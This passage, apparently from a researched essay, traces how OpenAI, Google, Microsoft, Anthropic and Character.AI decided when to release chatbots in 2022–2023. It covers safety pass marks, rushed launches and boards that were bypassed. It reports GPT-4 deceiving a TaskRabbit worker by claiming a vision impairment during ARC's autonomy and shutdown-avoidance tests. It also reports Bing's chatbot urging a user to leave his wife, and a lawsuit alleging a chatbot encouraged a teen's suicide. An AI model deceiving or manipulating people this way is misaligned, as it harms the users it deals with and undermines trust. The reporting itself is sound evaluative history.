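Solaiman also found that developers became more likely to close or limit access to language models after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were generally more open, while powerful models from large companies tended to stay closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, while OpenAI usually restricted access without closing it off. She suggested that larger models may need more careful safeguards, but the pattern does not prove that safety was the reason, since a company would also close a valuable model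 to keep it from competitors.

### The case for discretion

Nobody agreed on the tests, which gave the labs a reasonable excuse for not setting pass marks. Dinan and colleagues showed the problem by sending 180 offensive messages to Microsoft's DialoGPT and checking its replies with three automatic tools. A list of banned words flagged 0.6% of the replies, a toxicity-scoring service called Perspective flagged 18%, and a classifier trained on conversations flagged 42%. No reply was flagged by all three. If Microsoft had set a limit of 20%, DialoGPT would have passed with the first two tools and failed with the third.

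None of the tools was clearly right. On 500 messages that people had labelled, the word list caught 7% of the unsafe ones and the classifier 49%. The classifier also raised false alarms, and in another test it flagged a chatbot for saying it was "more of a whiskey guy".

Developers can also game a fixed test, and Dinan and colleagues admitted that theirs were "gameable". A developer could get a perfect score on the word-list test by blocking every word on the list, and the chatbot could still express the same hatred in other words. The Partnership on AI worried that researchers would hide serious risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. A lab with a strict pass mark might likewise avoid looking for faults that would make its chatbot fail.

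A lab may also choose the wrong thing to measure. If OpenAI had set a pass mark for political disinformation in 2019, it would not have covered the medical spam that OpenAI later had to deal with. OpenAI also found limitations in existing tests through experience with real users.

Google's experience with its image generators Imagen and Parti shows how discretion can work better than keeping a rule just because it is clear. Reviewers first stopped even Google's own staff from generating pictures of people, and the staff complained. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could detect and block the realistic ones. Google relaxed the ban to allow pictures of people without realistic faces.

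These arguments are stronger against a single permanent pass mark for the whole industry than against a mark that a lab sets for itself. A lab could have used several tests, kept some of the test messages secret so developers couldn't train for them, and published a provisional mark for each kind of access. It could have changed a mark when it learned something new and explained why, much as Google did with its ban on pictures of people. Without a published mark, people outside the lab could not tell whether it launched a chatbot because the chatbot had improved or because a competitor had launched one.

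## November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and keeps GPT-4 back

In November 2022 OpenAI had two models that could run a chatbot. GPT-4, the stronger one, had finished training in August, and outside experts were still trying to make it misbehave. The other was GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, free to anyone who opened an account. It kept GPT-4 back until March 2023.

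### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. It used almost the same RLHF method as for InstructGPT, its earlier instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) said in the launch post that this time its human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

To show the difference this made, OpenAI compared two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit.

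OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, and a separate filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content. ChatGPT also declined to answer questions about people and current events, citing its lack of internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. But it could discuss politics, sex and religion more freely than Microsoft had allowed Zo to. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that some OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, had found the restrictions on the company's image generator, DALL-E 2, heavy-handed.

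OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing falsehoods and followed harmful instructions. It said the falsehoods were hard to fix, partly because RLHF had no source of truth to check answers against, and partly because a model trained to be more cautious also refused questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI did not publish how often any of these faults occurred or how rare they had to be before launch. An OpenAI employee had earlier told outside developers that an open-ended chatbot had to be incapable of harmful conversation, a standard ChatGPT did not meet.

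### From a shelved prototype to a two-week deadline

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers. Staff gave GPT-3.5 a similar conversational interface and debated whether to make it a narrower product, such as a meeting or coding tool, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four people who worked on the chatbot. In the autumn of 2022, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in favour of specialised tools, according to a Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025). They revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had thought the chatbot was really useful.

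The team had tested it on about 50 friends and relatives. Only about 10% used it every day, though two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign of lasting appeal, but about five daily users, all of whom knew the developers, would not have persuaded many companies to launch a product.

In mid-November executives told staff to release the chatbot in two weeks. Roose counted 13 days from the order to the launch, so the order came on about 17 November, the day Meta closed the Galactica demo. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, told The Verge that most of the system already existed but that nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities. The team therefore spent much of the remaining time on red-teaming. Scatter Lab, by comparison, had tested Lee Luda for six months and still missed serious faults.

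OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that staff saw the release as a chance to fix flaws in a two-year-old technology with the public's help. The label lowered expectations but did not restrict what people could do. Anyone with an account could raise any subject, unlike in Google's AI Test Kitchen.

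OpenAI staff expected ChatGPT to have a small audience. The Verge reported that most guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users in an internal poll, and that colleagues called a suggestion of one million wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), instead reported that the highest guess in a betting pool on the first week was 100,000. The Atlantic also reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch.

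The low estimates made a short test easier to justify. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would reach five people in an audience of 50,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, enough for the same fault to reach 100.

### Why OpenAI hurried

Roose reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would upstage the company by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. His sources were current and former employees who asked for anonymity because they weren't authorized to speak, and OpenAI declined to comment. He did not say which rivals the executives had in mind. Anthropic was withholding Claude then, Google had LaMDA, and DeepMind had Sparrow, so the fear was reasonable even if none of them was about to launch.

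The executives also thought that feedback on an older model could help them improve GPT-4, according to the same article. OpenAI's launch post asked for feedback and offered up to $500 in credits for the best reports of problems. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI later published with the new model, supports this motive. It states that OpenAI had used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 hallucinate less.

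Kim and her colleague Liam Fedus described a third motive to The Verge: Altman and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, believed in getting AI into people's hands quickly. Some of the team had seen other companies' chatbots fail and wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product, but Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. Kim and Fedus spoke on the record about events they had witnessed, but they did so two years later, while working for OpenAI, about its most successful product. The motive they described is also more flattering than fear of a competitor.

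The wish for feedback explains why OpenAI would release an old model, but not why it set a two-week deadline that ran through Thanksgiving. If OpenAI had only wanted feedback, it could have waited until January or invited 5,000 testers instead of 50. Fear of a rival explains the hurry better, so Roose's account is probably right about at least some executives, though nobody has confirmed it on the record. Forbes gives a related reason, the AI boom that Stable Diffusion and similar tools had set off. That boom could have made OpenAI hurry even without a particular rival in mind.

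### What the board knew

The board of a nonprofit oversaw OpenAI's commercial arm and was responsible for keeping the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning that mission to enrich insiders. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former directors testified about how the board had learned of ChatGPT.

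Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member in 2022, said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but it helped convince her that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported the same testimony. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had not told the board of the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

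Shivon Zilis, a third director, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without communicating with them. This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. She objected to the board being left out, so her complaint does not show that the directors considered ChatGPT unsafe.

Zilis is the least independent of the three. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted. When she recalled messages she had not remembered in her deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. Toner and McCauley had their own quarrel with Altman. Both were on the board that dismissed him in November 2023, and both left after he returned. Still, all three gave the same account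 under oath.

OpenAI did not deny it in its reported replies. According to Lopatto and Field, Altman testified that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board and that he believed he was an honest businessman. In neither remark did he say whether he had told the directors about ChatGPT. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew.

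At least three members of OpenAI's nonprofit board had no part in the decision to release ChatGPT. OpenAI could fairly argue that executives do not normally consult a board about a small demo of an old model, which is what most staff thought they were launching. But if some executives were rushing to beat competitors, the directors had good reason to want a say, because OpenAI had set up the board to put the mission ahead of commercial pressure.

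### Why ChatGPT survived and Galactica did not

ChatGPT launched 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica, and it also hallucinated. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that early users posted many of its mistakes, as Galactica's users had. Some researchers accused OpenAI of recklessness, and New York City's schools banned the chatbot. OpenAI left it online and began updating it within weeks.

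The two systems were trained very differently. Galactica was a base model, whereas RLHF had made ChatGPT better at doing what users wanted and more likely to challenge a false premise. It also helped that ChatGPT often refused to discuss real people at all. But OpenAI chose the Columbus example itself, and the first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT gave false answers, so better training can't be the whole explanation.

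Galactica and ChatGPT both carried warnings about false output, but Meta had promoted Galactica as a reference tool for science, whereas Altman called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. He later tweeted that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. These statements gave OpenAI the same defence that Meta had for BlenderBot 3.

ChatGPT's much broader audience was less likely to spot a mistake than the scientists who used Galactica. This made ChatGPT easier to keep online without making it safer.

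People also had more uses for ChatGPT that did not depend on facts. Roose reported that users asked it for poems, computer code and makeshift therapy. A poem can't be false in the way a literature review can, and a programmer can test code by running it. A chatbot that makes things up is still useful for such tasks, so many people had a reason to want ChatGPT kept online.

OpenAI was also better prepared to withstand criticism. Its launch post credited more than 80 people, compared with Galactica's eight, and the company did not have Meta's poor reputation with the public.

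Nobody can say how much each difference mattered, because they all changed at once, but two other cases help a little. Meta had made only modest promises for BlenderBot 3, which stayed online without becoming popular. This suggests that low expectations can protect a chatbot but can't make people want it. OpenAI had also been selling developers access to models that followed instructions, and these never attracted as many users as ChatGPT, so the free and simple chat page probably mattered as well as the training. The effects of usefulness and training are the hardest to separate, because RLHF was a large part of what made ChatGPT useful.

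### Seven months of work on GPT-4

While the public was trying ChatGPT, OpenAI was still preparing GPT-4. It had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, law, healthcare and disinformation. Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks also had access to early versions (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). OpenAI acknowledged that the experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

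One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemistry papers, looking up molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. The system started from a leukaemia drug and found similar chemicals that the tester could buy. The drug was a harmless choice for the test, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could earn money, set up copies of itself and avoid shutdown without human help. ARC gave it a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, but it still failed. In one task, however, it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

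ARC tested an earlier version of GPT-4, which was worse at solving problems than the one OpenAI released, and could not train it further for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released version and train the model further before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

The months of work improved GPT-4. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at sticking to a text it had been given. It also refused many dangerous requests that an early version had answered. OpenAI did not say what scores it had required for launch. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from the public, and called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

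The delay also differed in kind from Google's refusal to release LaMDA. According to Roose's sources, OpenAI spent 2022 working towards GPT-4's release, which it planned for early 2023. The tests could lead OpenAI to change the model and perhaps the date, but there is no sign that it seriously considered keeping GPT-4 in-house.

### The forecast that OpenAI did not follow

OpenAI also worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would set off a race in which companies lower their safety standards and develop AI faster. It wrote that this was one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding Claude.

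OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing and publicity, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter publicity strategy than the one for GPT-3.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 rather than waiting six more months, until September. The system card does not explain why OpenAI rejected the longer delay. It also does not state how large a reduction the forecasters expected, so readers can't tell how much benefit OpenAI gave up. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, which is a fair reason not to follow the result automatically.

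There are reasonable arguments against waiting to release GPT-4. The forecasters predicted the effect on acceleration, not whether a delay would be better overall, and a delay would have deprived people of a useful tool. Holding GPT-4 back in March also could no longer have prevented a race, because competitors were already hurrying. Google had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT and was speeding up its own products. But OpenAI could not easily use that argument, since it had caused much of the hurry itself while withholding GPT-4 partly to avoid it.

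A quieter launch might not have helped much either. OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent releases that low-key publicity has a limited effect when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. It probably had ChatGPT in mind. Altman had announced the chatbot with little fanfare, but its users spread the word. When Brockman tweeted in December that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange.

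### GPT-4 in India

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished preparing it. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested a version in India through its search engine, Bing. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review powerful models before release, but it had not reviewed this test.

Microsoft, in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, described the board as a safeguard it had adopted well before any law required one. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to review any model that reached certain levels of capability, either before its first release or before one of them put it into a product. Microsoft wrote that they had established the process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4, but did not mention India in that passage.

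In February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot had alarmed users in the United States, Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently encountered it months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may have been true of the first tests, but Microsoft did not mention that a later one had involved GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the unreviewed test to Roose (2024). He said the board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's version of the article still includes that denial. After publication he reversed himself, saying that Bing had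 run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but he had turned down a strong incentive to keep quiet. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, at the risk of losing shares worth about $1.7 million. Microsoft's correction is even better evidence, because the company had nothing to gain from contradicting its own denial. The correction confirms the test and the missing review, but the claim that the board failed to act on warnings about Bing's behaviour still depends on Kokotajlo's account.

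Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI readiness team, raised the case again at the 2026 trial. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) According to TechCrunch, she testified that the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow safety procedures when models became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI, though this has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

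Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI had done something similar with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about a hypothetical in which Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His answer to a hypothetical is not evidence that Altman did this.

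The board's job was to decide on a model before users saw it, but Microsoft had already tried this one on the public in India by the time the board approved it. The trial was small, and an early model mixed into search results is much less exposed than a public chatbot. None of the accounts mentions a penalty for Microsoft.

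## 2022 to 2023: how withheld chatbots reached the public

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer left Google because it would not release LaMDA, and they opened their own chatbot service to the public before Google released one. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. When it gave hostile replies, Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot online. Google released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in March, after the success of ChatGPT had changed its leaders' attitude to risk. Anthropic launched Claude the same month, when it judged that public chatbots had come closer to Claude's level.

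### Character.AI and the lawsuits

De Freitas and Shazeer launched Character.AI in 2022, with characters ranging from Socrates to a generic psychologist. Shazeer later said the pair had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup", Fox Business reported. They left Google about a year before ChatGPT came out, so they didn't leave because of its success.

A public product gave them many ordinary conversations to learn from. Engagement rose by more than 30% the first time Shazeer applied feedback from users, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. But engagement, like Microsoft's measure for XiaoIce, can rise even when conversations are bad for users.

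In 2024 both men returned to Google under a deal valued at about $2.7 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. That October, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself at 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character and that it had encouraged him to kill himself. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she wanted the court to hold the companies strictly liable for foreseeable harm to minors. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm even if it was not careless. Her complaint called Google a "co-creator" of Character.AI because it had contributed money, staff and technology, according to The Verge Today.

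After Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced parental controls and a separate, more restricted model for users under 18. In October 2025, facing more lawsuits, it announced that it would ban these users from open-ended chats (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). By January 2026, Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle cases in four states. Calvert (2026) listed Shazeer and De Freitas among the defendants likely to settle in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

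Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also mentioned the company's struggle to earn revenue.

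These events support one of the concerns of Google's staff, but they don't prove that Google was right to refuse. By December 2022, the Google group that reviewed products against the company's AI principles had documented that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. However, no account of Google's earlier refusals mentions this danger. Although LaMDA's safety rules banned encouraging self-harm, raters applied them to individual replies, which is a poor way to detect a dependency that develops over months.

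The lawsuits also don't show what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA. Google could have agreed to any of the releases De Freitas and Shazeer asked for without offering a companion for teenagers. Because the lawsuits were settled, no court decided whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death, and the company gave several reasons for its bankruptcy. The problem also extends beyond companion services. Fortune (2026) reported that families had brought similar cases over ChatGPT, including one over the death of a 16-year-old, for which OpenAI denied responsibility.

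Google's refusal to release LaMDA kept this kind of chatbot from the public only briefly. It left the decision to Character.AI, a start-up with a much smaller reputation to protect, and Google became a defendant anyway. No one has publicly compared Character.AI's first model with LaMDA, so it is impossible to say whether it was safer.

### Google's nine days in December

About a week after ChatGPT's release, a Google employee asked at a company-wide meeting whether keeping LaMDA from the public had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the worry was that mistakes by a Google chatbot might make people stop trusting the company's other products,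 such as search. Dean added that Google wanted to get language models "out into real products" but had to get it right.

At almost the same time, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). On a Friday shortly before Christmas, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told four employees to redo the slides they had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on product safety, because the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. If the nine days began with ChatGPT's launch on 30 November, that Friday was 9 December, within a few days of Dean's answer.

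Walker's slides were for the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who had decided in 2021 that Google would launch no large language model without a full review. They met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Deccan Herald reported. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed products against the AI principles, attended and described the meeting to her staff in a recording. She said Walker was "talking at" the executives and telling them this was the company priority. He asked for their concerns, but also said, "Let's get in line." Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reported that he told them to fast-track AI projects, and that some replied they would maintain safety standards.

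The council could therefore still raise objections, but Pichai had already decided that Google would move quickly. Google called the emergency a "code red". Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since 2019. They returned for meetings about AI and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search.

### The new pass marks

Google had published no pass mark for releasing a chatbot. Internally, it scored a product's readiness in several categories before launch, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg report. In December Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Products would still need 100% in areas such as child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for "fairness", Google's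 term for reducing bias.

If 100% is a perfect score, the change would let a product fall short by 15 or 20 points instead of one. Nobody has explained publicly what a point represented, so outsiders can't tell how many more biased replies that would allow. She suggested the figures at a meeting, and it is unclear whether Google adopted them exactly.

According to a slide presentation from the following weeks, Google planned more than 20 new AI products for 2023 and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing them. Product teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and a "green lane" would speed up approval by the staff who checked for fairness and ethics.

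Google relaxed its standards more for some products than for others. For a version of search with a chatbot, the presentation listed accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation as priorities. For other products, Google set a lower standard and would try to curb toxic, dangerous and false output rather than prevent it. One method was to block certain words, although Microsoft's experience with Zo had already shown how much offensive text can get past such a filter.

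This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a company deliberately lowered its standards. It comes from a company document and a manager's remarks to her staff, both from before Google announced Bard. The reported reason for the change was competition. Neither source, as reported, cited any improvement in LaMDA.

Google's leaders also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment", employees told Bloomberg. OpenAI had just had great success with a "research preview". Calling a product an experiment would also affect how much say Google's reviewers had.

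### Microsoft puts a chatbot into Bing

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a version of Bing with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Around May 2022, ethics specialists and other employees had warned in several documents that the technology behind it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some staff thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong.

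Microsoft had rules for such cases, but five current and former employees told the reporters that the company did not enforce them consistently. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team, once one of its largest groups of technology ethicists, to other parts of the company. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March, about five weeks after the launch.

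Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Microsoft also said it had limited the initial release and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content.

Three days after the launch, Mollman (2023) linked Microsoft's new lead over Google partly to what the company had learned from Tay. Soon afterwards, users began publishing disturbing conversations with the chatbot. In one, it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The reported warnings were mainly about disinformation and did not mention this kind of behaviour, though people in India had apparently seen something similar during Microsoft's earlier tests.

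Microsoft called the new Bing a work in progress and limited the length of chats, hoping to make aggressive or creepy replies less likely. This should help because a language model treats the conversation so far as text to continue. After an hour of argument or flirtation, a plausible continuation is more of the same. Starting a new chat removes the earlier text. The limit does not make the model itself safer, and it also cuts off long conversations that are going well.

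### Why Bing's chatbot stayed online when Tay did not

In 2016, Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and promised to bring it back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot online while working on its hostile replies.

Unlike Tay, which tweeted in public, Bing's chatbot replied to one person at a time, as Zo had, and its best-known replies were more unsettling than hateful. Microsoft could also quickly fix part of the problem with Bing, but it had no equally simple way to stop Tay from composing offensive tweets.

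Bing's chatbot was also far more useful than Tay, because it could look up current information to answer questions, while Tay could only make conversation. Users and Microsoft would both have lost something if Microsoft had withdrawn it. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that January. Tay had been an experiment with no comparable business at stake, but the new Bing challenged Google's search business, which Deccan Herald valued at $149 billion.

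In an internal email in March, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that worrying now about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error", and that the first company to launch a product wins in the long term. He wrote this after Microsoft had decided to keep Bing's chatbot online, so the email can't prove why it did so, but the policy he argued for was clearly the opposite of the one Microsoft had announced for Tay.

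The technology had therefore improved since 2016, while Microsoft's standard for keeping a chatbot online had dropped. The drop in the standard is harder to measure, because nobody knows what Microsoft would have done in 2023 if its chatbot had praised Hitler. But in 2016 the company treated a known fault as a reason to keep a chatbot offline until it was more confident, and in 2023 it was willing to look for a solution while the public kept using the product.

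### From Bard's announcement to its release

Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. It opened Bard to a group of "trusted testers" first and promised a public release within weeks.

In one of Google's promotional clips, Bard produced the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had photographed one in 2004, 17 years before the telescope's launch. Google had chosen the example and could have checked it, so the mistake suggested that answers nobody checked might be even less reliable.

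On 2 March, employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, at another company-wide meeting (Mollman, 2023). Krawczyk said that "Bard is not Search". He told staff that chatbots like Bard were good at producing human-sounding text but not at making sure it was true, and asked why search should be their first big application (Fortune, 2023). This description of the technology was sensible, and it also lowered the standard that people would apply to Bard, much as Meta's warnings had done for BlenderBot 3.

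Google had asked its employees to try Bard before the launch, and some reported dangerous answers. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

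In March two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it was not ready despite its safeguards. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. In a statement to Bloomberg, republished by Insurance Journal, she said that the decision was not hers alone and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

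The two sides disagree about whether Gennai made Bard look less dangerous. They disagree much less about whether she left out the recommendation, since she gave a reason for doing so. Neither account establishes whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the launch. The leaders either approved Bard without knowing one of the most important results of the review or knowingly overruled it, which they had the power to do.

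Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority and Google was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. The company had cut at least three people from its responsible AI team in January, including the head of governance and programmes, as part of about 12,000 job losses. Google also said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of debates among its staff, so their objections may have affected the launch even though they did not stop it.

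### Had the model improved?

Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. Some employees thought the company had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. LatestLY reported in 2026 that Pichai has since maintained that Google moved to a rapid rollout once the technology was good enough. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said Google had already planned to release the chatbot fully at the end of 2022. If he was right, ChatGPT sped up Google's policy more than it reversed it. But he had left the company by then, and nobody else has confirmed the plan.

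Google did not publish safety and accuracy scores for Bard that could be compared with LaMDA's. Bard ran on a "lightweight and efficient version" of LaMDA, which Pichai compared to a "souped-up Civic", according to The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*. In Google's earlier tests, smaller models without the extra training supported fewer of their factual claims. The version Google released may therefore have been less accurate than the one it withheld, although later training could have made up the difference.

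Bard still invented facts after its release. In April 2023 Pichai said in a television interview that nobody had solved the hallucination problem, Fortune reported. Google added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make Bard produce misinformation and succeeded on eight out of ten topics, according to Fortune. Because the group was trying to get past the safeguards, its result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users got false answers, but it shows that determined users could still misuse Bard.

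In October 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified about the delay at the trial of the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. He said it had not been "quite yet responsible" to give the technology to users because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that the Justice Department instead argued that Google had held back to protect its search monopoly, and cited Google's speed after Microsoft's move as proof.

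Google's speed is good evidence that it could have launched a chatbot earlier, but it doesn't explain why it didn't. A company worried about false answers could also have moved quickly once its leaders decided to accept more of them. Raghavan named factuality as a reason for the delay, but Pichai said a month after Bard's release that factuality was still unsolved, so if that was the obstacle, Google launched Bard without removing it.

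Lower standards explain the timing much better than a safer model does. The evidence for them is specific, can be dated, and comes from several places inside the company. The model may also have improved, particularly by producing less toxic text, but the evidence for that is mostly general statements from Google.

Google remained more careful with search. In October 2023 it still offered its search tool with AI-written answers only in the United States, India and Japan, to people who had opted in, with a disclaimer about its limits. This matches the January presentation, which set a stricter standard for chatbot search. It also fits the concern Dean expressed in December, since people who lost faith in an "experiment" called Bard might still trust Google's search results.

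### Claude's release

Anthropic could release Claude without abandoning its stated reason for withholding it, because other companies had already released chatbots. By early March 2023 the public had been using ChatGPT for three months and the new Bing for one. Bing's chatbot was already running on GPT-4, a more advanced model than the original ChatGPT, as Microsoft soon confirmed. Anthropic opened Claude to approved customers on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name, and to the general public in July.

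Anthropic appears to have applied the same rule in 2023 as in 2022, but outsiders could not check whether the company had loosened it, because the rule was first published six days before the launch. The rule also set no minimum level of safety for Claude itself.

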